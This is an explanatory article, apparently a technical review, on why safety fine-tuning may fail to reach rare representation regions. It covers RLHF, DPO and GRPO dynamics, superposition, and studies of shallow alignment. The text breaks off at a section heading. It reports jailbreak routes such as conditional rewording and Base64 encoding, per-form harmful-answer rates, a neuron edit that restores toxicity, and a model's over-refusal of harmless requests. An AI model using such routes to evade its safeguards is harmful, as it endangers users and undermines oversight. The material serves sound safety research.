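# Whether safety fine-tuning reaches rarely activated regions of a model's representation space

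## Safety fine-tuning and what counts as a rarely activated region

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse or avoid harmful outputs. It comes after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and it uses a much smaller and narrower set of prompts and responses. Some inputs can therefore produce internal states in the finished model that its safety data rarely or never produced. How far safety training changes the model's behaviour in those states is an open question.

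In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, 100 harmful requests as plain commands, and it refused them all. When they reworded the same requests as conditional sentences, it complied with 24. They then tested 16 models of up to 70 billion parameters, counting a request as answered if any of ten attempts drew a harmful response. Every model answered the most requests when they were worded as conditionals. Compared with commands, this wording raised the share of answered requests by 15 to 71 percentage points. People often phrase requests as conditionals, so the rewording is hardly a sophisticated attack.

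In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) showed that Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused a question about tools for cutting down a stop sign but answered it when it was written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. They called this failure mismatched generalisation, because the model had probably learned to read Base64 in pretraining but its safety data probably contained no Base64 examples.

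### What the training optimises

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a list of similar questions, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A typical safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal.

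Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. The language model then writes its own responses and learns to score well on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

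Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response from the model $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward. The last term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, at a price $\beta$. For each prompt the ideal solution has a closed form, which Lambert derives:

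$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one, so the ideal RLHF model is the old model with its responses reweighted. A harmful response with a low reward becomes less likely, but its probability stays above zero if the old model could produce it and the reward is finite.

The objective averages the reward and the KL penalty over prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so neither term applies to prompts outside the dataset. Training changes the model's behavior on those prompts only as a side effect of changing weights that all prompts share.

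Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It takes a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ to the same prompt. Let $s(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$. DPO then minimises the average, over all the pairs in the dataset, of

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c)-s(y_r)\,]\big)$$

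where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the gap counts, and Lambert notes that both probabilities often drop, the rejected one further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability flows to responses that appear nowhere in the data. If so, DPO can change a model's behaviour in places that nobody looked at, with no guarantee about the direction of the change.

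### Activations, directions and superposition

At each token position a language model maintains a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}}+\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$$

Each layer adds to the vector at each token position twice. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation, and the space of all possible activations at that layer is the representation space.

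A direction is a line through this space. Researchers often find one that tracks a concept or a behaviour. Projecting an activation onto that direction gives a single number that indicates how strongly the concept or behaviour is present. A feature here is a direction that responds to some recognisable kind of input, such as French text or a mention of a dog. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which the activation is a sum $h=\sum_i f_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero on most inputs.

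Superposition means that the network represents more features than the space has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Rare features can share the space this way because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with one another.

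The feature directions still overlap. Moving an activation one unit along one arm of a regular pentagon raises the readings along the two neighbouring arms by about 0.31 and lowers the readings along the two far arms by about 0.81. A later nonlinear step can filter out some of this interference. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and can keep the overlaps much smaller, but a change that training makes for one feature can still disturb others that never appeared in the training data. How much this matters in a large model is hard to say because, as Shi and colleagues stress, the true features of a trained network are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them.

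### Five meanings of "rarely activated"

Claims about rarely activated regions often conflate different kinds of rarity. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) notes that the "depth" of safety training may have several dimensions. At least five kinds of rarity are worth distinguishing.

The most familiar kind of rarely activated region corresponds to a type of input that the safety data lacks, such as an encoding, a language or a grammatical form. Whether an input is rare depends on which training data one counts. Klerings and colleagues looked at the last sentence of each user prompt in three open post-training collections and found that commands made up 59 to 87 per cent, depending on the collection and the stage. In two of the three collections, the safety portion alone was more balanced between commands and questions, yet models trained on those collections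 still had the weakness. They attribute this to the imbalance in the rest of the data.

A context can also be rare because of what the model has already written in its response. If the safety data pairs harmful requests with immediate refusals, training seldom covers the point fifty words into a harmful answer, even when the request itself is ordinary.

A rarely activated region can also be defined more geometrically, as the directions along which activations vary little on the safety data. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those activations at some layer, their variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top\Sigma v$, which is tiny for some directions. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied something related, the directions in which safety training *shifted* the activations of Llama 3 8B. One dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller ones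 tracked features such as role-playing and hypothetical narrative. A small shift and a small variance are different measurements, but both are reasons to look beyond the largest direction.

Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that rarely fire. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Features that rarely fire do not necessarily have low variance. One that fires on one token in 10,000 with strength 50 contributes about as much variance as one that fires on every second token with strength 1. A survey of the main directions of variance could therefore include a feature that almost never fires and miss one that fires often but weakly.

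The last kind exists only in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. An expert that the router seldom selects on safety prompts contributes little to the responses, so it receives little direct training signal.

A region can be rare in one of these senses and common in another. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple probe on activations from commands to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Its accuracy was a modest 70 per cent or so, where guessing gives 50, but it was about as accurate on the other grammatical forms. So a conditional request is an unusual input that still produces a fairly usual harm signal. The researchers also tested a version of Gemma-2 9B whose training included refusals after partly harmful answers, which addresses rarity in late positions. The extra risk from the worst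 grammatical form only fell from 25 to 19 points, so covering one kind of rarity did little for the other.

### Two senses of reach

"Reach" can also mean two things. In the weak sense, safety training reaches a region if it changes the activations, features or next-token probabilities there. In the strong sense, it reaches the region if the model's behaviour there becomes safe.

The answer to even the weak question depends on how change is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning left the overall geometry of activations largely unchanged but substantially changed the sparse features inside them. Features for computer code changed even when the task involved no explicit programming. This is an example of weak reach far from the training data, but it isn't evidence about safety.

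A fair test of the strong question must also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones. Gemma-2 2B refused all the harmful commands it was given, but it also refused 25 of 100 harmless commands that resembled them.

One experiment by Klerings and colleagues separates the two senses well. They took the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, which has had only pretraining, and fine-tuned separate copies on a sample of instruction data with no safety examples, with safety examples phrased only as commands, or with safety examples in mixed grammatical forms. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at least once in ten attempts.

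| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Declarative statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Question, present tense | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past tense | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future tense | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive voice | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

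With no safety examples, the model gave no harmful answer in ten tries to 73 per cent of the declarative statements. Much of that region was already safe before safety training, so testing only the finished model would have overstated the training's effect. For past-tense questions, safety examples phrased as commands clearly helped, cutting the share that drew a harmful answer from 86 to 58 per cent, but the model still answered more than half. How safely a model behaves in a region after training therefore does not show how much the training affected that region.

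The experiment is small, with one base model and 100 harmful requests, all in English. A gap of a few points, such as the one between 90 and 85, could be noise, but the larger gaps are hard to explain that way.

### Two opposed expectations

We might expect safety training to correct a model's behavior only on inputs similar to its training examples. The objectives average over the training prompts, and RLHF and DPO also discourage large departures from a reference model. Pretraining data is far broader than any safety dataset, so the model keeps many abilities that no safety example exercises. Some evidence from models' internals is also consistent with this expectation. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) studied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning on synthetic tasks, and found that they made minimal changes to the feed-forward weights. Those changes steered unsafe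 inputs into the weights' null space, the set of vectors that the weights map to zero. Such a specific change could easily miss an unsafe input that the model represents differently.

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a broader version of this view, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which style of response to use. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, and points to reinforcement learning that improves reasoning across many tests. This is a good objection to calling all later training superficial, but a weaker argument about safety, because a model can improve broadly at mathematics while still refusing only familiar kinds of harmful requests.

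The other expectation is that safety fine-tuning affects more than the prompts it trains on, because prompts share weights and concepts. In a model without experts, every token passes through the same weights, so an update made for one prompt changes the computation for the rest. Elhage and colleagues note that representing features as directions may also let a model generalise well beyond the neighbourhood of its training examples. If many wordings activate the same "harmful request" direction, linking that direction to refusal should make the model refuse them all. Lambert also reports that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction tuning does.

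If, as *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2026) argues, safety behavior has no separate place in the weights, it can draw on the weights the model uses for other tasks, but later training on unrelated tasks can also damage it.

Training on harmful commands could teach a model to refuse all harmful requests or only those phrased as commands, since both rules fit the examples equally well. The results in the table fall between the two. Safety examples phrased only as commands lowered the rates for questions by 27 to 36 points, which shows transfer to forms those examples lacked, but they barely changed the rate for conditionals. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a conjunction of harmful meaning, grammatical form and perhaps other cues. Their mixed-form run is consistent with this conclusion. The conditional rate fell to 8 per cent once the safety examples no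 longer shared the command form.

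## How training updates spread through the weights

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one prompt can change its behaviour on others. The size of this side effect depends largely on how much the prompts' activations overlap.

### One update in one layer

Consider a single linear layer, which multiplies an incoming activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $y=Wx$. Training computes an error vector $d=\partial L/\partial y$, whose entries give the rate at which the loss $L$ would rise if each output rose. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through the term $W_{ij}x_j$ in the output $y_i$, so its gradient is $d_i x_j$. For the whole matrix, the gradient is the outer product of the error and the input:

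$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=d\,x^\top$$

A gradient step of size $r$ replaces $W$ with $W-r\,d\,x^\top$. If a different activation $z$ then enters the layer, the output differs from what it would have been before the step by

$$\Delta y=-r\,d\,(x\cdot z)$$

The change in the output always lies along the line of $d$, and $z$ affects only its size and sign, through $x\cdot z$. For vectors of length 1, $x\cdot z$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose $d$ has length 1, $r$ is 0.1, and moving the output along $-d$ makes refusal more likely. If $z$ is identical to $x$, the cosine is 1 and the output moves 0.1 towards refusal. At a cosine of 0.1 it moves 0.01, and at 0 it doesn't move. At −0.1 it moves 0.01 away from refusal, so training the model to refuse one prompt makes it slightly less likely to refuse another.

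The same arithmetic shows how training can have weak reach without strong reach. Suppose training raises a refusal score by 4 on $x$, and the model refuses on $z$ only if the score there rises by at least 2. With a cosine of 0.6, the score on $z$ rises by 2.4 and the model refuses. With a cosine of 0.1, it rises by only 0.4, so training has changed the score on $z$ but the model still complies.

The cosine between two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the typical size is 1/64. A single update therefore typically has about 1.6 per cent of its full effect on a random direction, and that effect is as likely to be harmful as helpful.

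Over a whole training run the effects add up to $-r\sum_i d_i\,(x_i\cdot z)$. If 10,000 examples all have the same error vector and their overlaps with $z$ are random, with a typical size of 0.016, the overlaps mostly cancel and the total is about 1.6 times the full effect of one step. If every overlap is 0.1 instead, the total is 1,000 times that effect. A slight overlap therefore has a large total effect when it has the same sign across the dataset.

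Plain gradient descent leaves a layer's output on $z$ exactly unchanged if $z$ is at right angles to every training activation at that layer. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used this fact to protect a model's general abilities. They collected activations from general tasks as the columns of a matrix $K$ and removed the part of each safety update $\Delta$ that acted on them. The remaining update satisfies $\Delta K=0$, so $(W+\Delta)K=WK$. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they report better safety with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. In practice the protected directions were never perfectly separate from the rest, so they had to treat overlaps below a small cutoff as zero.

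Their method shows that safety training can leave chosen regions nearly untouched, but it also limits what the training can reach. If a harmful request produces activations that are combinations of those in $K$, the update cannot change the layer's output on that request either. Ordinary safety training has no such constraint, and the overlaps depend on the model and the data.

### What the one-layer result leaves out

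Some layers also add a bias, a vector that does not depend on the input. Its gradient is $d$, so a step changes the output by $-r\,d$ for every activation, including those at right angles to $x$. Many recent language models have few or no biases, but their activations can share a component that acts much like one. If a shared vector accounts for a tenth of the squared length of every activation, and the remaining parts are at right angles to it and to each other, any two activations have a cosine of 0.1.

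Features also correlate. A harmful request in plain English and the same request in Base64 may both activate features for a chat conversation, an instruction and a user's turn. An update on the first can then affect the second, even if the model represents their content quite differently, so 0.016 is a useful baseline but a poor estimate of the overlap between two real prompts.

The derivation also holds $z$ fixed, whereas training usually changes the earlier layers too, and so changes what arrives at this one. If the incoming activation becomes $z+\delta$, the output changes, to first order, by

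$$\Delta y\approx -r\,d\,(x\cdot z)+W\delta$$

The second term can be large even when $x\cdot z$ is zero. In a model with dozens of layers, it may well be the main way an update reaches an unfamiliar input.

The choice of optimiser also affects how updates spread. Most developers use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so that weights with small gradients still move by a reasonable amount. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. Take $x=(1,\,0.1)$ and $z=(-0.1,\,1)$, which are at right angles. Plain gradient descent on $x$ changes nothing at $z$. Adam's first step behaves as if the input had been $(1,\,1)$, whose product with $z$ is 0.9 and with $x$ is 1.1, so the change at $z$ is about 80 per cent of the change at $x$. Later steps average over many examples and are less extreme, but Adam still doesn't guarantee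 that training on one activation leaves those at right angles to it unchanged.

### From one layer to a whole model

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended this kind of analysis to whole language models. They asked how one training step on a given example changes the model's predictions on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their framework to safety prompts, writes the answer for a single predicted token as

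$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the training example, the whole-model counterpart of $d$. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the gradients for the two inputs overlap, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. For a single linear layer, $\mathcal{K}$ reduces to the number $x\cdot x'$ and the earlier result returns. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses the equation only for the first token of the response, on the grounds that this token largely determines whether the model refuses.

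In a deep network, every weight matrix contributes to $\mathcal{K}$. Each contribution depends on how much two inputs overlap in the activations that enter the matrix and in the ways the matrix's output affects their final scores. An unfamiliar prompt could have a small overlap with the safety data at one layer and a large one at another, and the contributions add. The equation is also only a first-order approximation for one small step, and $\mathcal{K}$ changes during training, so computing it once is not enough to predict where a full training run will have an effect.

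Overlap in this sense is how similar two examples are to the model, which may differ from how similar they are in meaning. Ren and Sutherland propose that this overlap explains some hallucinations. After fine-tuning, a model may answer one question with phrases or facts it learned from the response to another.

In a diverse dataset, the overlap between any two examples is usually small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the same framework, ignores most of these cross-effects when it analyses a short stretch of training. It must include them for DPO because, although one rejected response barely affects the model's predictions on other prompts, the effects of thousands accumulate until even the preferred responses become less likely.

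The thesis and Ren and Sutherland trace this to what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and one training step penalises the third. If the step acts directly on the raw scores with a step size of 1, each unpenalised score rises in proportion to its token's current probability. The new probabilities are about 83, 14 and 2 per cent. The second token loses almost a third of its probability although no example penalised it, and the most likely token gains all the probability the other two lose. This is one explanation of where the lost probability goes in DPO. Whether the effect makes the model safer depends on which response was already the most likely.

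DPO also ties the preferred and rejected responses together. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed that one step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c)\approx C\,(\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\approx C\,(g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2)$$

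with $C$ a positive number. Say the squared lengths are 1 for the preferred gradient and 4 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 1.5. The preferred response then falls by $0.5C$ and the rejected one by $2.5C$. If the lengths are the other way round, the preferred response rises by $2.5C$, but the rejected one also rises, by $0.5C$. In both cases the gap widens and the loss improves. The second case is bad news for safety, since the rejected response is usually the harmful one. Yuan and colleagues observed both patterns when they trained models on a dataset of summaries, and found that the two gradients overlap more when the responses share more tokens.

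The same first-order reasoning extends to a response $u$ that appears nowhere in the data, perhaps to a prompt that doesn't either:

$$\Delta\log\pi(u)\approx C\,(g_u\cdot g_c-g_u\cdot g_r)$$

Preference training makes a harmful answer in an unfamiliar language less likely only if the answer's gradient overlaps more with the rejected response's gradient than with the preferred response's. If it overlaps heavily with both, the answer's probability could stay the same.

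### The responses that reinforcement learning never samples

In supervised fine-tuning the developers supply the response, so they can train a model on text that it would almost never have written. RLHF has to work with the model's own responses. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-V(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

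and training estimates it from samples. If the model gives a particular harmful response once in a million attempts, that response has about a 1 per cent chance of turning up in 10,000 samples. Usually, then, its low reward never enters the calculation. The ideal RLHF solution reweights every possible response by its reward, but a training run can only approach this for responses that it samples or that share enough with them.

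Sampling is not sufficient either. When all the samples for a prompt earn the same reward, $r(x,y)-V(x)$ is zero for each of them and the prompt contributes nothing. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general bound:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,s^{2/3}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to $x$, $L$ is the response length in tokens, and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the model's scores depend on its weights. If $s$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. For a given $s$, the bound is the same whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible.

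Razin and colleagues expect this to be a problem when training tries to reverse a model's habit or when the prompts differ from its pretraining text. Both can easily apply to safety training. The Adam optimizer doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and such prompts still contribute very little to that gradient. In three of seven text-generation datasets, they found many inputs on which the early language models GPT-2 or T5 earned low rewards with almost no variation. Reinforcement learning improved those inputs much less than the others. These were small models on ordinary text tasks, but the result is relevant to how far training updates spread. The model used the same weights for the stalled inputs as for those that did produce a signal, and this evidently wasn't enough to fix the stalled ones.

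A short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning helped a great deal. For some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1 per cent of the inputs reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found the same problem in current safety training. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. When they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a reward of safe or unsafe, half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe and so taught the model nothing. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both kinds with probability

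$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For $G=8$, the probability of a mixed group is over 99 per cent when $p$ is one half, 57 per cent when $p$ is 10 per cent, and about 8 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent. Because the formula is symmetric, a prompt that the model answers safely 99 per cent of the time also produces a mixed group only about 8 per cent of the time. Training is therefore slow to remove the last harmful responses.

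Other terms in the objective still affect training when the reward gives no signal. Many developers add a bonus for varied output to encourage exploration. Chen and colleagues show that when every response the model is likely to produce is unsafe, this bonus only spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe response. On difficult prompts, they observed that unsafe responses stayed frequent and became more varied.

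They then added supervised training on safe reference answers and made several other changes. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, plain GRPO had lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses only from 38 to 33 per cent, while the new method lowered it to 3 per cent. On the two DeepSeek models, the new method did about as well as plain GRPO on HarmBench but clearly better on a set of jailbreak prompts. The missing signal seems to be a severe problem for some models and a mild one for others. Because they made the changes together, it is hard to say how much the reference answers contributed.

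### How many weights change

Even if safety training changes only a few weights, its effects may not be limited to a few kinds of input.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Across ten models and seven reinforcement learning algorithms, among which they include DPO, training changed only about 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 per cent. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread over almost every weight matrix, except the small normalisation layers. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first runs and did as well or better on the tests they tried.

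They attribute the sparsity of the updates mainly to training on text the model was already likely to produce. Supervised training on the model's own selected outputs changed only about 9 per cent of the weights, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed more than 90 per cent. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference. If they are right, safety training on refusals written by someone else would change far more weights than training on refusals sampled from the model.

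An update that changes few weights can affect more activations than one that changes them all. In a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, adding the same small amount $\varepsilon$ to every diagonal entry changes only about 0.02 per cent of the weights, but it changes the output for every activation $z$ by $\varepsilon z$. The update $d\,x^\top$ can change all 16.8 million weights, but it leaves the output unchanged for every activation orthogonal to $x$, which is a space of 4,095 dimensions.

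Rank, the number of independent input directions an update affects, is a better guide than sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced updates with 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible rank. In a square matrix of width 4,096, that leaves only about 8 to 33 dimensions in which an activation would be unaffected. So the measured updates were sparse but affected nearly every direction. This is good evidence for weak reach but little evidence about strong reach, because a direction counts toward the rank even when the change along it is tiny. Rounding can also turn a low-rank update into a high-rank one.

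Rounding also affects the count of changed weights. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that is lost to rounding. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) that rounding causes much of the apparent sparsity. When they raised the learning rate so that small changes became large enough to store, most of the sparsity vanished. Mukherjee and colleagues had also treated any difference below 0.00001 as no change, which can hide real changes in very small weights. With a stricter test, Zhu and colleagues still found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

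The visible changes keep landing in the same places, which precision alone cannot explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.55 to 0.60 (where 1 means identical sets), compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They attribute this to a bias in the optimisation. In their account, each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's predictions only slightly, and the structure of the pretrained weights determines which weights change. The updates tended to avoid "principal" weights, the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning tended to change them. When the researchers scrambled the structure of two layers without changing what the model computed, the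 overlap between runs in those layers dropped to chance.

If different datasets change many of the same weights, a map of those weights reveals more about the pretrained model than about the prompts that training covered. This is another reason not to infer the reach of training from the location of the changes. Off-principal changes are also not necessarily in rarely activated regions. The principal directions of a weight matrix are the ones it amplifies most, which need not be the ones that inputs most often produce.

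Zhu and colleagues mainly studied reasoning training that rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. They found similar patterns in models trained as agents and in two Llama 3 8B models trained on preferences for following instructions, one of them with DPO. None of this was safety training, so it is plausible but untested that the patterns also occur there.

### Weights that promote toxic text

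An older study followed a safety-related change all the way from the weights to the output. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B produce less toxic text. They looked at the neurons in the feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the layer computes

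$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

$\sigma$ is close to zero when the activation points away from the key, so each neuron adds its value vector only when the activation falls in a particular region of representation space. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 value vectors most similar to it. Several of these vectors clearly promoted insults or obscenities.

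DPO cut GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic vectors. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers combined to shift the activations out of the regions where the toxic neurons become active. In Llama 2, which has a slightly different kind of neuron, the shift mostly closed the gates that control the toxic vectors. Amplifying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons in the trained GPT-2 returned its toxicity score to 0.458. Similar edits to Llama 2 undid only part of the improvement.

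The region that produces toxic text therefore survived, and training shifted activations away from it. An input that resists this shift, or starts further inside the region, could still trigger toxic text. But the shift applied quite widely. DPO used Wikipedia sentences as prompts, with toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the toxicity score fell by more than half on a separate set of web prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity. In GPT-2, much of the shift came from neurons that are inactive on most inputs but still output a small negative value. Changing their value vectors adds a similar small amount to many different activations, much as a bias would, which helps explain why the shift applied so widely.

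Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's effect on toxicity passes through the toxic neurons. In four models without DPO training, ranging from GPT-2 medium to Llama 3.1 8B, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activation levels. This reproduced 2.5 to 24 per cent of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the feed-forward layers. Somewhat more than half of the neurons moved activations away from the toxic direction and the others moved them towards it, so the improvement was a small net difference between two large opposing sums. When Yang and colleagues applied the changes from all the neurons that moved activations away from the toxic direction, they recovered most of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B and produced a larger drop than DPO had in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

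This kind of balance could fail on unusual inputs if they activate a different mix of neurons and the two sums no longer cancel in the right proportion. Neither study tested this, and both measured how models continue toxic text, which is a simpler behavior than refusing harmful requests.

### Safety and other skills share directions

If safety training affected a distinct part of weight space, researchers could study that part or protect it during further training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* describes a search for such a part in two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

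The researchers subtracted each model's base weights from its aligned weights, ranked the directions of the change by size, and took the top directions as a candidate safety subspace. Because the aligned models had also learned to follow instructions, they repeated the work with base models fine-tuned only on safe responses. They then trained the finished models further on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, and compared these later updates with the candidate directions.

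Neither the mathematical nor the harmful updates were concentrated in the candidate subspace, but the part of an update that lay there had an unusually strong effect, whatever the update was for. The table shows the results for the mixed data when the researchers kept only the part of the update in half of the available directions, either the top half or a random half. Accuracy is the percentage of school-level maths problems solved. Harmfulness is an average score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst.

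| Model | Measure | Before further training | Random half kept | Top half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 47 | 52 | 55 | 60 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 61 | 64 | 65 | 73 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | 74 | 75 | 75 | 81 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

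For the two smaller models, the top directions accounted for more of the gain in mathematics and more of the increase in harmfulness. The researchers conclude that these directions matter for learning in general, not specifically for safety. Removing them from an update likewise lowered both harmfulness and accuracy. The largest model fits this pattern less well, since the top half of its directions brought extra harm but no extra accuracy. This is weak evidence, however, because the differences are small and come from one model.

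Another test compared the main directions of different updates. In the models that the researchers had tuned only for safety, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If there were a safety subspace, the safety and harmful updates should overlap more with each other than either does with the mathematics update, because both would use that subspace, though in opposite ways. All the pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would.

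Activations showed the same kind of sharing. The researchers ran 5,000 mathematical prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the activations in the later layers. The directions for harmful and mathematical prompts overlapped well above chance, sometimes more than those for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. By the outer-product rule, a safety update at those layers will therefore alter the output on mathematical prompts, and later mathematical training will alter the output on harmful ones.

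These tests compare large subspaces, which can contain hundreds of directions. A single direction that determines whether the model refuses could lie inside a subspace shared by all tasks and hardly change the subspace's overlap score.

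## Why safety training acts mainly on the first tokens of a response

Although a language model uses the same weights at every position, safety training has tended to change its predictions much more for the first few tokens of a response than for the rest. Researchers call this pattern shallow alignment. A model trained this way can reliably refuse harmful requests and still continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

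### The change at each position

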